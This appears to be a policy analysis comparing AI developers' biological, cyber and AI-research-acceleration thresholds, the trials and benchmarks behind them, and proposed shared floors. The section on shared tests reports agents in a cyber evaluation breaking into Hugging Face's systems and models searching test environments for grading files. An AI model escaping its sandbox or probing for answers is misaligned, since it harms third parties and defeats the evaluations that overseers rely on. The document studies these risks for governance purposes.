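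The trial does not rule out that the models helped, because it was much too small for the observed completion rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. By their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this trial had.

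The models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with language models got that far. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, and the interval includes both a small disadvantage and more than a doubling. It seems most likely that the models helped modestly, but this trial can't establish that.

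The design limits what a drafting group can infer about a real threat. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate, partly simplified tasks. Many may also not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People with more practice, or with newer models, might benefit more.

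Trials like this one are expensive to repeat. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions and spent a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, helped pay for the trial. Each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the design. Other groups could use industry money in the same way, though it would be safer if people with no link to a funder decided on publication.

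Anthropic has run its own smaller trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human trial for Anthropic but none for the six other companies it examined. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical bioweapons scenario. One group could use only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic said it chose the internet for comparison because the internet is the most accessible alternative to an AI model.

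In later trials, also based on written work, Anthropic measured uplift of 1.82 and 1.97 times, just below its trigger of 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to mean much. Suppose the group without the model averaged 30% and the group with it averaged 59.1%, a ratio of 1.97. If the first group had averaged 29.5% instead, the ratio would have been just over 2. In groups as small as those in the earlier trial, one participant scoring lower than usual could reduce the average by that half a percentage point.

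Using a ratio as the trigger can also make the trigger unreachable. If people score 55% without the model, even perfect scores with it give a ratio of only 1.82, which is below the trigger. A drafting group could avoid this by also setting a limit on the score people achieve with the model. For close results, it could again require safeguards unless the whole plausible range is below the trigger.

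Anthropic's figures and the estimate of 1.4 from Hong and colleagues measure different things. Writing a good plan requires knowledge and organisation, while laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. The written trials are cheaper, but their results probably overstate how much a model would help with the whole task. Developers still rely on people for the hardest judgements. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, from September 2026, points out that Anthropic depends on human-intensive evaluations for its higher chemical and biological threshold.

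### AILuminate and joint grading

MLCommons' benchmark, AILuminate, tests a chat system's safeguards by checking how it responds to hazardous requests, whereas VCT and CyberGym test abilities. AILuminate's 12 hazard categories are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice (such as medical or legal). Only a few of these overlap with the extreme harms in frontier safety frameworks.

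The first full version had 24,000 prompts. Developers could practise on half of them, while MLCommons kept the other half hidden for official grading. A set of AI models judges whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules, since people could not read so many responses quickly. The grade depends on the share of responses that do:

| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
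| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference share |

The reference share comes from a pair of small, openly available models that did well on the test, so every grade except the top one depends on how those models perform. If the reference models break the rules in 2% of their responses, a system that also does so in 2% is "good". If MLCommons later adopts better reference models that break them in only 1%, the same system becomes "fair" without having changed. Relative grades suit buyers who want to compare products, and they encourage developers to keep improving. They are less suitable as a safety criterion, because "good" means only that a system is about as safe as the reference models, not that it is safe enough.

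The absolute grade has a different weakness, which is that it ignores how serious each violation is. A system could break the rules on 11 of 12,000 hidden prompts and stay below 0.1%, but 11 useful answers about weapons would matter much more than 11 mildly defamatory ones. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, so a drafting group concerned with catastrophic harm should use the grade for the relevant category instead of the overall one.

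AILuminate is still a useful example of joint work. Companies and academics agreed on categories, rules for judging responses, and a hidden set of prompts, as groups writing tests for frontier models must also do. Their task was easier in one respect, because an ordinary person could think of most of the prompts. Far fewer people can write questions about advanced biology, and keeping those questions hidden requires stricter security.

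### How shared tests stop working

Benchmarks can saturate quickly. By early 2026, less than two years after Cybench appeared, Anthropic's best model was solving nearly all of its tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On the harder ExploitGym, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time, so that test can still measure improvement.

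A saturated test can still be useful in a criterion. If the threshold is 50%, a score of 100% clearly shows that the model has crossed it. But the test is inadequate if the group needs a higher threshold, because it can't distinguish a model that barely reaches 100% from one that is far more capable.

Tests can also stop being useful while scores are still well below 100%. On the 100-question Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Reflection AI found that the top five of 13 open-weight models scored between 60% and 61%, so on average a single question separated first place from fifth. The models may be about equally good, or the remaining questions may be ambiguous or have wrong answers. A group can find out which by asking new experts to review the questions that every leading model gets wrong.

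Leaked answers are harder to detect. When a benchmark is built from past software flaws, as CyberGym is, the descriptions and repairs are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI had this concern about its own results and built a new version of ExploitBench for June to August 2026. Using recent flaws makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers, but the group has to keep replacing the flaws. OpenAI's new version is also internal, which makes leaks less likely but makes the score harder for outsiders to check.

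Developers can also train on test questions by mistake, or describe their training wrongly. In a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it had trained the model on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, as well as the public training questions. It had previously reported using only the training questions. The reported scores remained meaningful because they came from a separate, semi-private set that Anthropic had not used in training.

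Secrecy protects a test from leaks but makes its errors harder to find. SecureBio left a small part of virology out of VCT because it judged the material too hazardous, and it does not publish its newer biology tests. Other scientists therefore can't check all the questions and answers, as they could with an ordinary academic benchmark. A drafting group can ask a few vetted experts who didn't help write the test to review all of it, then publish the number of answers those experts disputed. It can also publish harmless sample questions, although these may not be representative of the rest.

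Agent tests can cause harm if testers don't isolate them properly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Models also explore their test environments in less harmful ways. When Reflection AI reviewed records from one set of agent tasks, it found that Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, had searched for files that might contain grading rules or other information about the test, but had found nothing that helped them. A shared agent test should therefore keep the answers and grading software outside the model's environment, block connections to outside systems, and name someone who can stop a run. Every developer that uses the test needs to follow these rules, because a leak or an escape at one company can damage the test for all.

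## Agreeing on biological and cyber thresholds

Developers' written policies agree more on biology than on cyber offence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similarly worded thresholds for models that would help people with little training to make a biological weapon. For cyber offence, Anthropic has no threshold, and the other two companies use different kinds of threshold. Developers are nevertheless closer to a common minimum threshold for cyber offence, because testers have a simulated attack that a model either completes or doesn't, and nobody has an equivalent test for biology.

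### The wording of the biology thresholds

The table compares the companies' lower biology thresholds, which concern attackers with little expertise. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind texts are as reproduced by Anterola and colleagues, and the Anthropic text is from version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's column may soon be out of date because the company was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

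| | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of text | April 2025 | July 2026 | September 2025 |
| Attacker | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Help from the model | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Significantly help" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
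| What the attacker does | Creates known biological or chemical threats | Creates or obtains weapons and deploys them | Whatever the scenarios contain |
| Severity | Not in the threshold itself | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Baseline | "Tools available in 2021" | None given | None in the threshold itself |
| Trigger | Capability | Capability | Outcome |

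OpenAI and Anthropic describe the attacker by skill, while Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources. A well-funded beginner and a virologist with little money would be classified differently under the two descriptions, so a group planning a trial with human participants would need to know which of them to recruit.

The companies' thresholds also differ in how far a model must help an attacker get. A model that helped someone grow a pathogen but not spread it would meet OpenAI's threshold but not a literal reading of Anthropic's. In May 2025 Anthropic's wording was "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so help with any one of these was enough. Anthropic has since changed "or" to "and", which may have been accidental but makes the threshold harder to reach.

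Anthropic's lower threshold no longer has a baseline either. In the May 2025 text, Anthropic compared attackers who had the model with attackers who had only the online resources of 2023, and assumed funding and up to a year of work. The current text has none of these details. Google DeepMind's baseline for cyber offence is a world "without generative AI". In practice this is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, because few people used language models before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

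Companies with similarly worded thresholds have reached different conclusions about their models. In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its threshold, as a precaution, because its tests could not rule out the ability. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 that August, while saying it lacked "definitive evidence". In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own threshold. The models may have differed, but the companies may also have wanted different amounts of proof before acting, and none of the three thresholds specifies how much is needed.

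The higher thresholds have less in common. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Anthropic has a threshold for novel weapons, while Google DeepMind has published no higher level.

### The Frontier Model Forum's common threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) compared the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and described an emerging consensus on one core threshold, the lower one. A model crosses it if it significantly enables people with "limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources.

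The companies agreed on less than this suggests. Every company qualified the uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledged that developers still had to judge for themselves how much uplift that meant. It also called the choice of baseline an open question. They fully agreed only that it was important to measure uplift for low-skilled attackers, although several companies also had thresholds for experts.

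Even the level names don't match between companies. Microsoft's Critical level included helping a low-skilled person develop and deliver a known weapon, while OpenAI rated helping a novice create one as only High. Readers who learned that a model from each company had reached "High" would therefore know little about whether the two were equally dangerous.

Meta's threshold instead described what attackers achieve, for example that small groups with low or moderate skill "consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols. Amazon similarly required that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. These words matter because a beginner who succeeds once in ten attempts has had significant help but isn't reliable. xAI, which isn't among the six companies, departed further from the common threshold because its 2025 limit (since dropped) measured refusals rather than ability.

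The Frontier Model Forum intended the threshold mainly to prompt further assessment or safeguards, since information alone doesn't give anyone a laboratory or materials. It advised developers to look at several abilities together rather than rely on any single test. These abilities include expert-level reasoning, help with acquiring materials, troubleshooting of protocols, help with releasing a weapon, and independent biological research. The Forum added that nobody yet knew which combination of results would establish that a model had crossed the threshold.

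OpenAI's threshold still fits the Forum's wording well, and Anthropic's fits apart from the requirement to deploy. Google DeepMind's has moved away from that wording. In May 2025 its threshold was significant assistance to "a low-resourced actor" that substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties. By September the company had replaced this with expected harm. If companies agree only because they happen to use similar words, that agreement can weaken whenever one of them edits its document.

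### Anthropic's trouble with its own wording

Anthropic has admitted that its biology thresholds are hard to apply. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, it wrote that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes" the lower threshold.

At the time, the higher threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable attackers make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave such help if the wording was taken at face value. It nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because a very literal reading did not match the risk the policy was meant to address. It said it would probably revise the wording.

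Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026). To meet the threshold, a model now has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to such weapons. The policy's footnotes explain that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use such a model to do work, from design to release, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

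The revised threshold is harder to reach in one way, since the model must now substitute for a specialist rather than significantly help. It is easier to reach in another, since the weapon now has to be only as damaging as COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far worse. The new text is also more testable in principle, because a trial could compare teams that have the model with teams that have a specialist.

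Still, Anthropic rewrote the threshold about a month after conceding that its model met the literal wording, and a company that only wanted to avoid the consequences would do the same. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies' revisions had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation unless companies publish change logs with reasons. Anthropic does publish a log, and the old wording was poor, but the log's one-line reason isn't enough for an outsider to check whether the new wording is only clearer or also more lenient.

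Neither version specifies a test. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet say in advance exactly which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks developers for a strong argument, and accepts that they may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

### Why biology has no usable floor

A shared minimum threshold could avoid these wording problems by relying on a test. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test on which models can still improve their scores, that people outside a single company have validated, and that covers a biological attack from planning to release. They divided the attack into planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it, and evading detection.

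| Test | Room for higher scores | Validated | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | Enhancement |
| Long written questions about biological threats | No | Yes | Planning |
| ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | Little | Yes | Planning to enhancement |
| TroubleshootingBench | Yes | Partly (OpenAI only) | Enhancement and formulation |
| Predicting what a genetic sequence does | Yes | Partly (Anthropic only) | Enhancement |
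| Uplift trials with experts | Does not apply | Partly (Anthropic only) | Planning to delivery |
| Agent tasks with biology tools | Unknown | Partly (OpenAI only) | Acquisition |

No test meets all three requirements. The uplift trials come closest to full coverage, but only Anthropic runs them and others can't replicate them. No test specifically covers delivery.

Anterola and colleagues judge biology somewhat more strictly than cyber offence here. They note that nobody has independently replicated the results on The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, yet they use it for their cyber floor. The more important difference is how much of an attack can be tested. Testers can let a model attack an entire fake company network, but they can't let anyone carry out a biological attack, and a trial with a harmless organism covers only the laboratory work.

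Experts can't fill the gap with records either, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how many people attempt one in a year, how often they succeed, or how much harm results. Anterola and colleagues point out that any estimate of these would remain an informed guess, because there are no outcomes to check it against. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND compared teams that planned attacks with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. But it graded whole plans, so it can't show which stage a model makes easier, and it used models that are now old.

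### A floor for later

Anterola and colleagues describe what a biological floor might look like once better estimates exist. Experts would estimate a model's effect at each stage, and repeated simulations would combine their estimates. Safeguards would start if the model at least doubled an attacker's chance of success in about a tenth or more of the simulations (the 90th percentile). The improvement would also have to be concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery, the hardest stages for a beginner. The doubling is only an example, taken from Anthropic's trials.

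They add this last condition because they think better planning doesn't change the chance of success while the later stages stay hard. This is wrong when the measure is a ratio. Suppose a beginner has a 0.2 chance of planning an attack correctly and a 0.001 chance of completing the later stages. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If a model raises the chance of planning correctly to 0.8, the overall chance quadruples to 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250, even though the later stages are as hard as before.

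It may still be reasonable to ignore this increase, because it adds only 6 successes in 10,000 attempts. But that is a reason to set the floor on the absolute increase. Drafters who kept the ratio and the extra condition could miss a real change in risk.

The later stages may not stay hard either. Anterola and colleagues cite systems that design gene-editing experiments for non-experts and others that guide laboratory work through smart glasses. In one project, AI agents designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) against the virus that causes COVID-19, and researchers then validated them in the laboratory. None of these systems has made a weapon, but they suggest that a floor based on the difficulty of practical work would need frequent review.

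A drafting group may not have to wait for all this. It could require safeguards for any model that outperforms virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anterola and colleagues reject that trigger because the best models already meet it, so the test would no longer distinguish between them. But a minimum standard is also meant to make every developer adopt safeguards, and this one would still do so for a company with a capable model and weak protections. Some of the safeguards would be unnecessary, since the largest trial with beginners found no clear benefit from models that scored well on the test. That seems acceptable in a temporary rule when the harm could be as severe as a pandemic, at least for models that developers offer through a monitored service. The rule would restrict downloadable models much more, because their users can remove the safeguards.

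### The wording of the cyber thresholds

The companies' cyber thresholds have less in common:

| | Threshold | Severity | Baseline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of flaws | Not stated | None | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Not stated | None | Capability |
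| Google DeepMind | The model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | "Without generative AI" | Outcome |
| Anthropic | None | None | None | None |

None of these thresholds specifies the attacker's skill. Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so companies could agree on a common version. But they point out that a model could meet one without meeting the other. For example, a model might be able to take over well-defended networks, but only at a cost per attempt higher than most criminals would earn from it. It would have the ability OpenAI describes, but might add too little expected harm to reach Google DeepMind's threshold.

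*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and objects that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. The wording arguably allows for this, since "including" makes automation just one example of removing bottlenecks. But a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could read it more narrowly.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already comes closer to what the critique asks for. It defines the risk of cyber offence partly as significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, which a model could do without automating an attack. A drafting group could use this definition to widen the threshold, although it describes a risk and does not set a threshold itself.

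In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic mentioned models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks, but said the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Anthropic dropped this category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, without settling the question, and version 3.4 still has no cyber threshold. The policy now covers what Anthropic calls the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves narrower legal definitions of catastrophic risk to separate compliance documents. Perhaps Anthropic considers most cyberattacks too small for this policy. If so, better wording from the other companies wouldn't persuade it to add a threshold.

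### The proposed cyber floor

Anterola and colleagues propose that the common cyber floor be any full completion of The Last Ones within a fixed budget. With a yes-or-no trigger, drafters don't have to defend a percentage, and a first completion marks a real change in what models can do. Anterola and colleagues add that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute independently identified a meaningful threshold around the point where models first completed the attack. This last reason is weaker than the others because OpenAI doesn't mention The Last Ones in its threshold and also had other evidence about GPT-5.5, such as a score of 81.8% on part of the CyberGym benchmark.

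Drafters would still have to agree on the number of attempts and what the safeguards are. Anterola and colleagues intend the floor to help companies set and audit their thresholds, not to be the only basis for deciding whether a model may be released.

They propose further steps above this floor for more dangerous abilities. One would cover finding and exploiting real software flaws without human help, tested with the full CyberGym benchmark. The highest would cover complete attacks on well-defended targets. These steps matter more for current policy than the floor does, because AI systems are already finding many flaws. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of several AI agents that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

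The higher steps aren't ready to use. Anterola and colleagues give no CyberGym score that would trigger safeguards. They describe the full benchmark as far from saturated, with a top success rate of about 20%, but this figure comes from a 2025 study. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of the benchmark, using OpenAI's own harness. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the older figure understates what current models can do. Anterola and colleagues also propose no test for complete attacks on well-defended targets, and The Last Ones has no active defenders.

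Finding flaws and turning them into working attacks are separate skills that can advance at different speeds, so the steps don't form a single scale either. One outside analysis put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at developing attacks, while its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Anterola and colleagues would therefore track the two skills separately. TitanCA combines several agents, which raises a further problem. If a threshold applies only to individual models, a developer could combine models that fall below it into a system that exceeds it.

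By September 2026, OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical, a level for which Anterola and colleagues had found no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The proposed floor would be most useful for developers that are catching up, while the leading companies need to agree on the higher levels.

### April 2026

Two releases in April 2026 show the difference a cyber threshold makes. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The UK AI Security Institute found that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and could complete The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues report that it also found a previously unknown flaw on its own and produced five novel exploits, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and classified it as High. The company added safeguards, started a Trusted Access programme and published its test results.

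Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. They also conclude that it was well ahead of GPT-5.5, because it completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 2. But the 6 successes came from a later version of Mythos Preview, and two equally able models would differ by at least this much about one time in six. The evidence that Mythos Preview belonged above the threshold is much stronger than the evidence that it was better than GPT-5.5 at this test.

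Anthropic's policy did not require it to respond, but it still limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws in important software. This may well have been a stronger safeguard than a public release with safety filters, since Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting customers reduces exposure far more than such filters do.

The missing threshold mattered because Anthropic could have decided differently without breaking its policy. Version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect five days before the announcement, made clear that the company remained free to take measures such as pausing development whenever it thought them appropriate. Anthropic seems to have used this freedom well, but outsiders had no commitment to judge the decision against and couldn't assume that the company would do the same with its next model.

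OpenAI's decision was also less automatic than Anterola and colleagues suggest when they describe it as a response to a trigger set in advance. OpenAI had set the trigger's wording in advance, but not the result on The Last Ones that would meet it. The proposed floor would have applied to both models on any of the published counts, leaving the companies much less room to decide whether it did.

### Disagreements that better wording would not settle

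Some of these differences are mainly about wording. The companies could settle who counts as a novice by describing the people to recruit for a trial. They could agree on whether an attacker must deploy a weapon or only make one to meet a threshold, and stop using "High" and "Critical" for different things. None of this would require new research or make a company accept much more risk.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose beginners complete a laboratory task 20% of the time with the tools of 2021, 45% with the AI models already available, and 50% with a new model. The new model multiplies success by 2.5 against the older baseline, but by only about 1.1 against the newer one. On the same data, it would cross a threshold of a twofold increase only if the older baseline were used. Companies that choose the newer baseline accept the increase that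 earlier models caused, so a drafting group has to discuss whether that increase is tolerable as well as how to word the criterion.

In biology, the main disagreement is about evidence. Nobody knows how much the best models help with the practical stages, but better trials and expert estimates could reduce the uncertainty. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, is working on such methods for the European Union. Even with perfect estimates, companies would have to decide whether doubling the risk of an attack is too much, which depends on how likely an attack was to begin with.

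The people drafting a shared threshold also have to decide how sure a developer must be that a model has crossed it before acting. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that with Astra it acted after a few days of evaluations, before it was sure. A company that waited for proof could use the same wording and tests but act weeks later. A shared threshold therefore needs to specify whether safeguards start when a model has been shown to have an ability or when the developer can no longer rule it out.

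The tolerable level of risk may also reasonably differ between the two domains. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological and cyber misuse are relatively low-stakes for models that a developer can withdraw, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before it grew. This is plausible for fraud and ransomware, where attacks are frequent and victims often report them. It is much less plausible for a pathogen, since the first successful release could be catastrophic and withdrawing the model would not stop the disease. The argument supports a more lenient threshold for common cybercrime than for biological weapons, but not for models whose weights anyone can download or steal, because the developer cannot withdraw those models.

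## Agreeing on a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

A model that helps to build better models doesn't harm anyone directly, so drafters can't divide an attack into stages or count victims. Anterola and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the speed of progress. Defences against hacking and biological attacks might not keep up with each new model, and developers might understand their newest models less well, which would make it easier to lose control of one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* also raises the second concern, saying that AI self-improvement could create "new challenges for human control of AI systems". The companies have no precedent from which to estimate these harms, so they base their thresholds on how much faster AI improves.

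### The companies' wording

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of text | April 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Speed-up | "Double the rate of progress" | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time | "Substantially accelerating" |
| Duration | None given, but the explanation uses one year | "Several months" | None given |
| Compared with | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | Progress in 2024 | "Historical rates" |
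| AI's part in it | Automation has plausibly caused much of the doubling | The model causes the speed-up | The developer has used the model to speed up its work |

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", regardless of the pace of progress. Anthropic's threshold also applies if the company expects the rate of progress to double, so it can act before the doubling appears in any score.

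Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would therefore bring an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less.

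Anthropic has since replaced the April text with version 3.4 of its policy, but it still measured itself against a factor of two in its August risk report. OpenAI's wording may change as the company rewrites its framework.

OpenAI's wording has drawn the most detailed criticism. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational improvement", how to compare one generation with another, or how long "several months" is. The post proposes halting when METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, reaches two months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This rule would be clearer, but somebody would first have to build much longer tasks. Anterola and colleagues rejected the same measure because, by May 2026, few of METR's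 tasks were still too hard for the best models.

### Comparing twice the rate with five times the rate

Anterola and colleagues argue that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can be equivalent if "several months" means three. Suppose a developer works at *m* times its normal rate for *T* months. It makes *m* × *T* months of normal progress, and *T* of those months would have happened anyway, so

extra progress = (m − 1) × T

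At twice the normal rate for a year, the developer gains (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months. At five times the normal rate for three months, it also gains (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 extra months.

The equality holds only for those two durations. A developer could work at three times its normal rate for years without ever meeting the five-times rule:

| Pace over one year | Extra progress | Doubles the year's progress? | Meets the five-times rule? |
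|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the normal rate | 12 months | Yes | No |
| Three times | 24 months | Yes | No |
| 4.9 times | about 47 months | Yes | No |
| Five times for three months, then normal | 12 months | Yes | Yes |

Anterola and colleagues choose the five-times rule as the common floor because it takes a more capable model to trigger it, so a company with a stricter threshold can accept it without changing anything. They also consider it compatible with Google DeepMind's threshold, but the word "substantially" in that threshold is compatible with almost any number, so this shows little about what Google DeepMind would accept.

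A minimum threshold based on extra progress would close most of this gap. Safeguards could start once a developer had gained 12 extra months of progress within any period of up to a year, whether in a short burst or at a steady pace. OpenAI would have to accept a stricter rule than its own, however, because steady progress at twice the usual rate doesn't meet its current threshold.

### The five-times rule and Claude Mythos Preview

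To measure progress, Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and stays useful as long as some of those benchmarks are unsaturated. A company's latest leading model, *n*, has score *Cₙ* and release date *tₙ*. Its rate of improvement over the company's previous leading model is

rₙ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) / (tₙ − tₙ₋₁)

With *r₀* as the rate in a fixed baseline period, a model crosses the threshold if

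rₙ / r₀ ≥ 5 and tₙ − tₙ₋₁ ≥ 3 months

The comparison uses the most recent model that is at least three months older than the new one, because a company could otherwise avoid the rule by releasing models more often.

The worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 61 days older, so the rule compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and was 134 days older. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is 43.6 points a year. The baseline is the 357 days from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the score rose from 122 to 138, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.7, well below the threshold of five. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

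This conclusion doesn't depend on small errors. Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a graph, but even if every score were a point off in the least favourable direction, the ratio would be at most 3.4. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, because it depends on where the comparison starts:

| Earlier model | Points gained by Mythos Preview | Days | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
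|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 407 | 20.6 | 1.3 |

The score rose only 7 points in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the later jump may have made up for a slow period. A rule that uses only a few months of data can't distinguish a catch-up from a lasting acceleration. This is a reason to require a second measurement before treating a ratio near the limit as settled.

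Comparing later models fairly requires scoring them on the same index, and METR had such an index when it examined Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a period in which Anthropic completed several models that it hadn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is far below five. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would gain about 11 extra months of progress in a year, just short of a 12-month floor, although the interval runs from 6 months to nearly 22.

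### Problems with measuring a rate

The rule takes effect late. By the time a developer has worked at five times its normal rate for three months, it has made 15 months of normal progress, and the models that made this possible can now help build even better ones. Anterola and colleagues see the delay as a strength in a floor, because a company could hardly dispute an acceleration that had already happened. That makes the floor easier to accept, but it also gives no warning. Anthropic's willingness to act on an expected doubling is better in this respect, though outsiders would have to trust the company's forecast.

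Dating models by their public release makes the delay worse, because a company could postpone a release to stay below the limit while its researchers used the model internally. Leaving out internal models already affects the measurements. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including newer internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anterola and colleagues would ideally date each model from when it became available inside the company, which probably requires an auditor with access to internal records.

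The choice of index matters as well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the slope of the index changes little with the choice of benchmarks, but METR's range suggests that a shared rule should fix the analysis in advance as well as the index.

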